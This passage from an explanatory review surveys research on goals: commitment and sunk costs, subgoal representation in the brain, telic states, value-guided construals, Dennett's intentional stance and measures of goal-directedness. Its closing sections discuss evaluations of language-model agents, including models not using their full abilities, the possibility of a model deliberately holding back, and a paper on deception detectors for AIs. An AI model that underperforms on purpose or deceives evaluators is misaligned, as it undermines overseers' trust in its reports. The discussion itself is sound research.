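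If the account is right, practice can make behaviour automatic in two ways. It can form a habit, in which the outcome no longer affects the action, or it can compress the reward function, so that the person still judges every outcome but by a simpler standard. A risk of compression is that someone who has learned that all the goals are purple may go on treating purple as success after the goal has changed. Molinaro and Collins connect this to *value capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for cases where a simple measure, such as a score, replaces the richer values it was supposed to represent.

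### Why people stay with a goal

People can keep pursuing a goal after a better one appears, which they would not do if they simply compared the options at every step. In experiments that Molinaro and Collins review, people had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as they could. After they had planned a route, a disruption that looked random moved them closer to the target they had not chosen. Most people kept to their original target, even though switching would have been faster.

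The usual name for this is *sunk-cost bias*, which means letting time, effort or money already invested influence a decision even though it can't be recovered. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so they continue with a failing project to avoid accepting the loss. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that this cannot be the whole explanation, because people also become attached to goals in which they have invested nothing. They cite a 2022 study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which children and adults chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before choosing, and others learned it only afterwards. Those who learned afterwards tended to keep their choice, though they had not yet invested anything in it.

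This is better evidence against the sunk-cost explanation than the grid experiments provide, because people in those experiments had already put some effort into planning. It suggests that choosing a goal can be enough to make it harder to give up. Sunk costs may still matter once people have started, and people might also keep a choice because they want to seem consistent.

Holton and colleagues propose that this stubbornness is useful, partly because it saves mental effort. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe and concentrate on planning the shopping. Switching between tasks also takes effort, but that can't fully explain the stubbornness, because people readily change how they pursue a goal. If the nearest shop has no lasagne sheets, they may drive to another one rather than cook something else. Holton and colleagues describe evidence that people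 often choose a goal by a model-free method, which takes little computation, and then use model-based planning to reach it. Stable goals also help other people, such as a housemate who has agreed to buy the pasta.

A second function is to protect a decision from temptation. People seem to discount delayed rewards roughly *hyperbolically*, for example by dividing a reward's value by 1 plus the delay in hours. Suppose someone will pass a takeaway shop where a meal has a value of 6, and a home-cooked dinner, ready two hours later, has a value of 10. Eight hours before reaching the shop, the person values the takeaway meal at 6/9, or 0.67, and the dinner at 10/11, or 0.91, and so prefers the dinner. At the shop, the values are 6 and 10/3, or 3.3, and the preference reverses. This reversal cannot happen with the fixed discount factor γ of standard reinforcement learning, because the ratio between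 the two discounted values stays the same as the rewards get closer. A person who discounts hyperbolically can therefore do better by deciding early and refusing to reconsider.

Goals can also provide motivation when the ultimate benefit is too distant or abstract to guide each action. Holton and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may play football for exercise or company, but once the game starts they try to win, because "be healthy" gives no guidance on where to kick the ball. Here the goal adds a reward of its own, whereas the first two functions only require people to ignore the alternatives. The goal can also keep people playing after the game has stopped serving its original purpose.

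The argument is plausible, but much of it concerns life outside the laboratory, and in laboratory tasks persistence usually lowers people's scores. A better test would be whether commitment changes with circumstances. If commitment saves effort, for example, people should be more committed when there are many alternatives or when information about them is hard to get. Holton and colleagues list this as an open question.

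An account of commitment must also explain how people give up a goal. In the Rubicon model described earlier, a person stops comparing goals after choosing one, which doesn't make clear how they could later switch. Holton and colleagues suggest that people monitor how well they are doing on the current goal and reconsider it when their performance falls below some standard. Animals seem to use a similar rule, leaving a feeding place when it becomes worse than average without first checking every other place.

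In an experiment by Holton and others (*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*), participants paid less and less attention to changes in the value of the alternatives as they advanced towards a goal, but still responded when their own goal lost value. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, tracked their progress even between decisions. People with damage to this region were less prone to persist too long and did better at the task, which suggests that the region contributes to commitment rather than merely reflecting it.

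Progress may also matter because it helps people estimate roughly how soon they will reach a goal. *Building agency* (Aenugu, 2027), a dissertation defended in May 2026, proposes that people follow a goal's *momentum*, an easily calculated combination of how far they have come and how fast they are advancing. In its simplest form, momentum is progress multiplied by speed. Suppose one goal is 80% complete and advances by 4 percentage points a turn, while another is 10% complete and advances by 30. The first has a momentum of 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and the second 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. A person who follows momentum stays with the first goal, although it needs five more turns and the other needs only three. In games where participants could freely switch between goals, Aenugu found that momentum explained excessive persistence better than the alternative accounts tested. On this view, persistence is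 a side effect of a useful shortcut, so it can be adaptive in general but a mistake in a particular case.

### Goals within goals in the brain

Most goals that take a long time contain smaller ones. Making tea includes boiling a kettle, which is also part of making coffee. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* describes such a part as an *option*, which consists of the situations where it can begin, a policy to follow and the situations where it ends. An agent can choose among a few options instead of planning every movement. Holton and colleagues point out that options are often fixed routines, whereas people plan flexibly how to reach each subgoal.

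A person working through subgoals has to keep track of the current one even when nothing in view indicates it. In *The representation and valuation of subgoals in the human brain*, Grossman and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in the brain activity of 29 people. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The participants had to reach several subgoals in the correct order, using what they knew about how the environment worked.

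The researchers could decode the current subgoal from activity in the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex while participants made their decisions, and this information persisted over time. They also fitted the participants' choices with a model that plans towards subgoals, and activity in several frontal regions followed the values the model calculated. So the brain appears to hold the subgoal and evaluate actions against it, as a goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) does.

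Decoding shows that information about the subgoal is present in the brain, but not that the brain uses it to choose. *When breaking down helps you move forward* (Liang and Klein-Flügge, 2026), a commentary in *Neuron*, therefore describes the computations as candidates. The damage studies offer some indirect support. Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduce persistence in people, and injuries to part of the insula weaken rats' memory of what a food is worth. But those studies used different tasks, and neither tested subgoals.

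Other studies suggest that the brain separates the levels of a plan. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, people travelled between stations on a simulated underground network. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, in the upper front of the brain, reflected which line they were on. Activity in the hippocampus and another part of the prefrontal cortex reflected how close they were to their destination. Aenugu (2026), in *Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior*, also found separate neural systems for goals and subgoals in 29 people who could switch freely between them.

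People do not always pursue one goal at a time, however. In a study that Texas Children's, a hospital in Houston, described in August 2026, 19 patients with epilepsy used a joystick to chase targets that differed in speed and value. Researchers recorded from single neurons through electrodes that doctors had implanted to monitor the patients' seizures. The patients' movements fitted a model that blends several simple goal-directed strategies and continually changes the weight of each. Activity in neurons of the anterior cingulate cortex predicted large changes in the blend. A person chasing two targets may therefore move for a while in a way that serves both, without committing to either.

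## Does a goal shape how an agent sees the world?

The maze in the first section had the same five squares whatever the mouse wanted, as is usual in reinforcement learning. The designer first chooses the states and then assigns rewards to them, so a new goal changes only the rewards. Amir and colleagues propose that the goal comes first and determines which differences between situations the agent represents at all. For example, someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to represent which cars are taxis and which of those are free.

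They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under one concept because those things serve the same purpose. To a thirsty person, a mug and a coconut shell are both cups because both hold water, even if they have little else in common.

Few researchers dispute that goals direct attention. It is harder to say whether an agent also keeps a description of the world that stays the same when its goal changes.

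### The same input under different goals

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques to judge either the main colour or the main direction of motion in a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated which feature to judge, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Its choices depended strongly on the cued feature and only weakly on the other.

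The researchers recorded neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to control eye movements. They found no evidence that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it gets there. Information about both colour and motion reached the region, whichever one the monkey was judging. Mante and colleagues concluded that the same prefrontal circuit both selects the relevant feature and adds up the evidence for a choice.

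In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in rats. They trained the rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a series of sounds. Information about both features reached the frontal cortex, whichever one the rats had to judge. Rats that did the task equally well differed in how their brains selected the relevant feature.

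Some filtering may still happen earlier. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two kinds of model to the monkey recordings. In one, the prefrontal cortex received the same input under both instructions but processed it differently. In the other, the processing stayed the same and the input changed slightly. Both fitted about equally well, but even in the second the input was largely stable across the two instructions.

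These results count against the strongest form of the goal-first view, in which an agent does not represent differences irrelevant to its goal at all. Defenders of this view could reply that the animals regularly switched tasks, so a feature that was irrelevant to the current task would soon matter again.

An experiment on people found both kinds of representation. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) asked 30 people to imagine crashing on a desert island, where they could escape by lighting a signal fire or by anchoring a boat. They rated how useful each of 120 objects would be for each goal, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.12). They then lay in a brain scanner and imagined using each object for one goal or the other.

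In visual areas, the same object produced similar patterns of activity under both goals. In several prefrontal areas, two objects produced more similar patterns if they were about equally useful for the current goal. A wooden chair and a metal chair look alike, for example, but only the wooden one is useful for making a fire. But some visual and memory areas also reflected usefulness, and Castegnetti and colleagues found a prefrontal code for usefulness that was the same for both goals. So the brain seems to combine a fairly stable description of objects with an evaluation that depends on the goal, much as the standard picture suggests. *The representation of abstract goals in working memory* likewise reports that electrical signals from the front and back of the head differed in their sensitivity to goals and to stimuli.

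Wanting something can also bias what people report seeing. In a study that Molinaro and Collins describe, participants judged whether a blended image contained more of a face or a scene. They earned money for accuracy, plus a bonus whenever the correct answer was one particular category, regardless of what they answered. Their answers and brain activity still shifted towards the category linked to the bonus.

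Goals also affect how the brain represents actions. *Grasping actions and social interaction* describes experiments in which monkeys grasped an object either to eat it or to put it in a container. The researchers recorded *mirror neurons*, which respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches someone else do the same thing. Many responded differently to the grasp depending on its purpose, whether the monkey was acting or watching. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* reports that, in one parietal region, an average of 53% of mirror neurons fired more when the monkey watched a person grasp food to eat it, 17% fired more when the person grasped it to place it, and 30% showed no difference.

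However, the two grasps may not have been identical. *On the Evolution of Handedness* discusses differences in movement between grasping to eat and grasping to place, which could explain part of the neural difference. It also cites evidence that individual neurons respond to the purpose of a grasp rather than to the object.

### Grouping experiences by what they achieve

Amir and colleagues turn the goal-first view into a mathematical theory. Like Bowling and colleagues, they treat a goal as a preference over probability distributions of histories, which they call *experiences*, but they do not require the axioms that would allow the preference to be expressed as a reward. Each policy produces one distribution, and a *telic state* is a class of distributions that are equally good under the goal.

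Their example is a walk to the park. Suppose there are six routes, two of which pass a café. If the walker only wants to reach the park, all six are equally good and belong to one telic state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes with a café separate from those without one. The same applies to ways of choosing a route, where the letters in the table label the telic states:

| How the walker chooses | Chance of passing the café | Goal: reach the park | Goal: get coffee on the way to the park |
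|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six routes at random | 1/3 | A | B |
| One café route a third of the time, otherwise one route without a café | 1/3 | A | B |
| Always the same café route | 1 | A | C |

Learning then consists of changing the policy until its experiences fall into a desirable telic state. To measure how far a policy has to go, Amir and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one distribution P differs from another, Q:

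D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log₂ [P(h)/Q(h)]

The sum runs over all possible experiences h. The *telic distance* is the smallest divergence between any distribution P in the desired state and the distribution Q that the current policy produces.

Suppose the walker picks among the six routes at random and wants to pass the café every time. The closest distribution that meets this goal splits the probability equally between the two café routes. The probability of each rises from ⅙ to ½, so the telic distance is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This distance also determines the chance of succeeding by luck. The probability that N random walks all pass the café is (1/3)ᴺ, or about 2 to the power of −1.58N. If practice raises the chance of taking a café route to two thirds, the distance falls to 0.58 bits, and it reaches zero when the walker always takes one.

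The theory describes what counts as success without first listing the states of the world, but it relies on other things that do not come from the goal. The walker needs a model of the town to predict where each route leads. Amir and colleagues assume that this model is fixed and take the possible observations and actions as given. In a related paper, they acknowledge that this replaces the problem of explaining states with that of explaining what the agent can sense and do.

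Telic states may also omit information the agent needs to act. For example, two street corners can be equally good places to be on the way to the park, but the agent must turn left at one and right at the other. Some goal codes for robots lost information about direction for the same reason. Amir and colleagues accept that choosing actions from the telic state alone discards information and may not be optimal.

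### How much detail a goal needs

*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) lets agents treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a threshold ε, because agents cannot detect very small differences in probability. Taken literally, this rule does not sort distributions into separate groups. If ε is 10 percentage points, 30% is equivalent to 38%, and 38% to 46%, but 30% is not equivalent to 46%. The paper's worked example avoids this problem by using fixed cut-offs.

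A threshold that creates more distinctions gives the agent more to represent, but reduces how much it may have to change its policy to reach a better telic state. A set of telic states is *telic-controllable* if the agent can reach all of them through policy changes that each stay within a limit on divergence.

Suppose the walker can change policy by at most 1 bit at a time and distinguishes only between passing the café every time and anything less. The desired state is 1.58 bits away, which is too far for one change. The walker also has no reason to make a smaller change, because passing the café on half of all walks counts as no better than passing it on a third.

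Amir and colleagues propose an algorithm that adds an intermediate state at the limit of what one change allows. In this example, that state would be passing the café on just under 90% of walks. The walker now has a reason to make the first change, and the second requires only about 0.16 bits. In effect, the algorithm gives the agent a new subgoal by refining how it categorizes its experiences.

Their example is a simulated walker that takes 30 random steps along a line and tries to finish in one region while avoiding another. They report that moving the target region slightly further away put it beyond a limit of 1 bit per policy change, so the algorithm added an intermediate state. But by their numbers, the walker could still have reached the original telic state in one change, because halving the variability of its steps and adding a slight drift towards the target would take only about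 0.46 bits. The example therefore illustrates the procedure but is not good evidence of when an agent would need it.

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, applied the theory to rats. In each trial, a rat smelled an odour that told it whether sugar water would be available in the left well, the right well or either. At any time, one well gave either a larger amount or a shorter wait than the other, and this changed between blocks of trials. The researchers scored each rat's experience with a weighted sum:

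score = [β₁(large − small) + β₂(short wait − long wait) + β₃(right − left)] / length

Each word in round brackets stands for the number of times that event happened. For each rat, the researchers chose the weights that maximized its score, subject to β₁² + β₂² + β₃² = 1. The weights on larger amounts and shorter waits were significantly higher than for simulated rats that chose sides at random, but the weight on the right-hand side was not. One example rat's reaction times were longer when its score was higher, but were not significantly related to the number of trials completed.

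The analysis shows little about how the rats represented their situation. Under that constraint, the best weights are the rat's own average differences in amount, waiting time and side, rescaled. These weights summarize what the rat obtained, and a rat that learned from ordinary rewards would also obtain more large and early rewards. Amir and colleagues compared the rats only with random choice, so the result cannot support telic states over the standard picture.

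### Simplifying the world to suit a goal

On a more conservative account, the goal and the world model are separate, but the goal determines how much of the world the agent considers. Abel and Ho give the example of a driver who knows all the bike paths in a town. The driver can leave them out when planning a route, because cars can't use them and so they don't affect the best route. In artificial intelligence, the related idea of *value equivalence* explains why an agent can plan well with an inaccurate world model, as long as the model preserves the values that matter for planning.

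Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose such simplifications by weighing their costs and benefits. A *construal* c is the set of causes and effects that a person includes when planning, such as "this wall would block me". Its value is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U is how well that plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of effects included. Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, only two of which affect the best route, and each step costs 1:

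| Obstacles included | Steps needed in the real maze | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 12 | −12 − 7 = −19 |
| The two that matter | 12 | −12 − 2 = −14 |
| One of the two that matter | 20 | −20 − 1 = −21 |
| None | 30 | −30 − 0 = −30 |

The best construal includes only the two relevant obstacles. The goal stays the same because every construal uses the same utility function as the full task.

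To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, the participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include.

People might simply notice obstacles near their path, so the researchers designed further mazes in which some obstacles affected the best route but lay far from it. This time, 78 participants saw two possible locations and said which had contained an obstacle. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, even after the researchers accounted for the memories of two other groups, one that had looked at the same patterns without planning and one that had followed a marked path through the mazes.

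In another version, participants had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them. They were more likely to inspect the obstacles that the model predicted they would need, and looked at them for longer. Ho and colleagues compared their model, value-guided construal, with ten other predictors, including distance from the path and the side effects of ordinary search. On every measure, removing value-guided construal from the combined analysis worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

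This is much stronger evidence than the rat analysis, though it does not show how people find a good construal. In their calculation, the researchers plan with every possible set of obstacles. Seven obstacles require 128 plans, which is far more work than planning once with the full maze. They present the calculation as a standard for judging people's choices and do not claim that people carry it out. The goal and the obstacles both changed from one maze to the next, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of changing only the goal.

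*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) brings this account closer to the goal-first view by letting the construal determine which objects appear in the agent's state. For example, a driver who represents only the car being overtaken might pull out into the path of another car. But that other car exists whatever the driver's goal is, and the goal affects only whether the driver takes it into account.

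### Goals as predictions

Goals and beliefs are even more alike in predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input. *On Goal-Models*, an online forum post, describes both as *generative models*, which assign probabilities to observations and actions. It treats beliefs as mainly about what the agent will observe and goals as mainly about what it will do. This develops the earlier suggestion that the same mental image can serve as either a belief or a goal.

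If goals and beliefs have the same form, an agent can compare them directly and act to reduce the difference. The post gives the example of an architect with a detailed vision of a great cathedral, including how its parts fit together. The architect can keep adjusting the design towards this vision without being able to score every possible cathedral. A utility function must score every outcome but may contain little information about how to achieve a good one.

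This works best when the agent is already near its goal. A school student who wants to run a large company cannot simply steer towards that outcome, and first has to compare plans by how likely they are to succeed. The post calls the idea inchoate and says it is unclear how the many partial models would agree on one prediction. A complete theory must also explain why an animal that predicts food and finds none keeps searching, when it could instead stop expecting food.

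A commenter on the post points to a working example, the *decision transformer*, a program trained to predict what happens in recorded games. To make it play, a user specifies that the player will win and has the program predict the player's next move. It plays reasonably well without a reward function, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win. It may copy moves that often accompany winning without causing it.

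### What would tell these accounts apart?

One useful test would be to let people plan a route through a maze, then suddenly hide the maze and name a new destination. If they had stored a full description of the maze, they should plan the new route about as well as the old one, but if they had kept only what the first goal required, they should do badly when the new route depends on obstacles that did not matter before. Ho and colleagues' memory results suggest that people would do worse in that case, but the researchers did not test it.

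Value-guided construal and telic states both predict that people neglect irrelevant details, so finding such neglect would not separate the two accounts. They differ more clearly over what happens to relevant knowledge. If the world model is separate from the goal, someone who knows that a wall blocks a corridor should be able to use that fact immediately for any new goal. The telic-state account would predict otherwise only if changing the goal also disrupted that knowledge, but Amir and colleagues give their agent a fixed model of its environment. They would need to specify how the goal changes this model before the test could count against their account.

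Brain recordings raise a similar problem. Amir and colleagues predict that the brain represents the motivational side of two experiences differently only if the animal prefers one of them. They also expect the representations of equally good experiences to differ in sensory and motor areas but become more alike at higher levels. The stable object codes that Castegnetti and colleagues found in visual areas are therefore compatible with the theory. In a stricter test, researchers would specify the higher areas in advance and look there for differences that have no bearing on the animal's goal.

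Repeating the dots experiment with some monkeys that only ever judged motion could help. Colour would never matter to those monkeys, so if information about it still reached the frontal eye field in the same way, the reply about switching tasks would fail. The prefrontal recordings alone could not settle whether the input changes with the goal, so recording from visual areas at the same time would also help.

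Amir and colleagues predict that agents using telic states will learn some tasks, such as visiting several places in order within set times, faster than agents that optimize a reward. A fair comparison would have to include an agent with a reward machine, whose internal states can also track progress through such a sequence. If the telic agent beat only an agent without this memory, the advantage could come from having more information about the task.

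The best test of predictive processing would separate what causes success from what usually accompanies it. Suppose an animal can operate both a light and a lever. The light often comes on before food arrives but has no effect on the food, while pressing the lever produces it. An agent that acts on predictions alone may switch on the light, whereas one that evaluates the consequences of its actions should press the lever.

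## When is it right to say that an agent has a goal?

Most of the research described so far assumes that an agent has a goal and investigates how the goal works. But it is not obvious which systems have goals. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so it is natural to say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at that temperature. Whether this is literally true depends on what having a goal involves. On one view, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. On another, something inside the system must represent the goal.

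### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends the predictive view by comparing three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when expecting a pot to burn. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended. This is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains gears or a chip. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what the agent ought to believe, given its experience, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predict that it will pursue what it wants based on what it believes.

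For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behavior in a wide range of cases, and there is nothing more to having them. He thinks this is an objective matter, but only someone who takes the intentional stance can see it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which he imagines a Martian who can trace every physical path but has no notion of belief or desire. The Martian would find an Earthling's correct predictions about people miraculous, because people's wants produce the same result through many different physical events.

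The strategy also works on some unlikely systems. Dennett uses it to describe apple trees as slow to conclude that spring has come, lightning as wanting to find the best way to the ground, and a thermostat as turning off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of this but thinks it counts too many systems as having goals. He proposes a *unity condition*, under which talk of goals is justified only if it unifies behaviour that no simpler explanation unifies. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and moves them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That rule covers everything it does, so "it wants food" adds nothing. Another animal might dig, chase or lie in wait, depending on the situation, and these actions may have nothing in common except that each is a way to get food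 in that situation. A thermostat fails the condition, because "it closes the switch below a certain temperature" already covers its behaviour. A system that could also close the blinds, start a fan or ask someone to shut the window would come closer to meeting it.

Bennett also allows for mistakes. An animal that snaps at a piece of bark may still be trying to get food, as long as the situation resembles others in which snapping would have worked.

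### Goals as internal states

Representational accounts usually require a goal to be an internal state that stands for an outcome, drives action, works together with beliefs, and can go unfulfilled. The last requirement is related to what philosophers call *direction of fit*. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge and there is none, the belief should change to match the fridge, but if they have the goal of having milk in the fridge, the fridge should change to match the goal. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan's similar distinction between *indicative* representations, which concern how the world is, and *imperative* ones, which concern how it will or should be.

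The thermostat meets these requirements surprisingly well. Its dial position represents a temperature and helps to control the heating, and the setting goes unfulfilled if someone leaves a window open. A metal strip that bends as the room warms up functions as a belief. But the strip and the dial can work together only to open or close one switch. A mouse that learns that the left arm of a maze is blocked can use this information to reach cheese today and water tomorrow. So the thermostat has a goal only on a lenient reading of "work together with beliefs". The stricter reading requires flexibility, much as Bennett's condition does.

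A representational account must also explain why the dial stands for a temperature and not, say, for the angle of a screw. *Teleosemantics* is the theory that a state's content comes from its function. A designer gives the dial its function, whereas natural selection gives functions to states in an animal's brain. A standard example is a state in a frog's brain that becomes active when something small and dark moves past, and makes the frog shoot out its tongue. According to Rusanen and colleagues, some versions of the theory base the state's content on what the frog uses it for, and others on what it has the function of responding to. In both cases, the state can fail to perform its function, which explains how a representation can be wrong. If the theory is applied to goals, a state stands for the outcome it has the function of bringing about.

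Bennett objects to tying goals to evolution, because people understood animals in terms of wants and thoughts for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. He thinks an animal's goals depend on how it would behave in various environments, not on how it came to be that way. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that people also recognised water long before they knew its chemical composition. But function may not identify a goal any more precisely than behaviour does. If the cheese was always on the right during training, training favoured reaching cheese and turning right equally.

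*Enactivists* doubt that this kind of control needs representations. Rusanen and colleagues quote the philosophers Erik Myin and Daniel Hutto, who hold that someone chasing and grasping a swirling leaf directs their actions at the leaf without representing it. The thermostat example supports their view, because the bending of the strip and the movement of the switch explain everything the thermostat does.

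Rusanen and colleagues reply that a large animal with many possible actions has to anticipate. A reinforcement learning agent that plans can use a model to predict the results of actions it has never tried, along with estimates of their value. Because the model and the estimates concern situations that do not exist yet, they cannot simply be reactions to something present. This is a good reply for agents that plan, but it does not apply to an agent that has only learned a list of moves.

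It is also doubtful that value estimates are goals, as Rusanen and colleagues suggest. If an agent expects a return of 0.81 and receives nothing, it should correct the estimate, so the estimate has the same direction of fit as a belief. The goal input of a goal-conditioned policy is a better candidate, because the agent should keep that input and change its situation to match.

Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) combines elements of both views. They ask whether the physical changes inside a system match how a rational agent's beliefs would change, and whether its actions are the best for some goal given those beliefs. Their test takes the system's internal states into account, but it requires only that the interpretation be consistent, not that it predict better than physics does.

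### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues quantify the intentional stance with a measure called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. Suppose a mouse is at a junction, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes there with probability 0.8. The proposed goal is a utility function U that equals 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

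The calculation first needs a prediction of how an agent with this goal would behave. The agent might be more or less competent, so there is one prediction for each average utility it could achieve. Each prediction is the most random policy with that average, which avoids adding assumptions about the agent. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action d in situation s is

P(d | s) = exp(βU(d, s)) / Σ exp(βU(d′, s))

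where the sum runs over all the available actions d′. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action. The score is

max over β of E[ln P(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of actions and E is the average over what the mouse really does. It measures how much better the goal predicts the mouse than random guessing does. In this example, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is then

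0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The same calculation gives scores for other mice:

| What the mouse does | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always turns right | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that avoids cheese gets the highest score because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as that of a mouse that seeks cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give the cheese-avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

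A mouse that always turns right scores zero for goal-directedness only because the cheese moves. If the cheese were always on the right, this mouse would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that follows the smell. The score therefore depends on the environment in which the mouse is observed. Psychologists change the value of the food when they test for habits for the same reason.

A thermostat that always chooses correctly between "on" and "off" would also score 0.69 if the room were too cold half the time. The measure thus matches Dennett's view of the thermostat and includes nothing like Bennett's condition. But the highest possible score rises with the number of decisions, so a system that faces many choices can provide much more evidence of a goal.

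If the goal is unknown, the observer can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. But if these functions can include preferences about the agent's own actions, every policy that always takes the same action in a given situation gets the maximum score, since a mouse that turns right might just like turning right. MacDermott and colleagues therefore usually consider only preferences about the results of actions.

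They tested both versions in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. As they widened the target from one square to four, the score for reaching the target fell, because success became easier and was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. The score with an unknown goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its behavior better than its training goal did.

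### Willing or able?

An agent that performs badly may lack the ability to do better or may not be making full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

where each result is an average. Suppose a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Two random blocks reach 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm if it measured as well as it can, and its towers reach 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of what ability it has.

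Everitt and colleagues tested each of a model's skills separately to find out what it could do. In one task, the model had to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit. The researchers recorded its errors and simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated every block that accurately. They then had the model build towers itself in the simulated world.

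The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Encouraging one model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. All these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

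The method assumes that a model tries harder on the small tasks than on the large one. If a model held back equally on both, its low effort would look like low ability. A low score also does not necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, because its training may have taught it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with taking many measurements. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

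### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved that behaviour cannot determine the reward function because, as *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2026) puts it, infinitely many reward functions make the same policy optimal. In the first section's maze, the mouse takes the shortest route to the cheese, where the run ends. This policy is optimal if the mouse receives 1 for the cheese, but also if it receives −1 for every step. So the mouse may want cheese or may just want to get out. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since every policy is then optimal.

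An observer who can change the maze can better identify the mouse's goal. Adding an exit without cheese, for example, would distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to leave. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, always acts optimally and keeps exactly the same goal in every environment. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

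Mistaken beliefs make it harder to infer an agent's goal from its actions. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or may believe that the cheese is on the other side. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. An observer can usually guess an animal's desires, such as food or escape, and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's desires and beliefs are often both uncertain.

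Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid to a target square. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. The model may have acquired a preference for picking up keys, or it may have wrongly expected to need one.

Starace and Soule instructed a language model to play characters with one of four motivations, such as wealth or safety, and one of nine moral outlooks, such as "lawful good". Programs trained on the characters' behaviour identified the motivation at least 98% of the time but the outlook at most 34% of the time. Goals were easy to infer in this experiment, but this does not contradict Ng and Russell, because the programs only had to choose among four known motivations and had learned from labelled examples. They also did worse when a different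 language model played the characters. The difficulty with moral outlooks is more instructive, because the same act can fit different outlooks. A character may help someone out of kindness or in the hope of a return.

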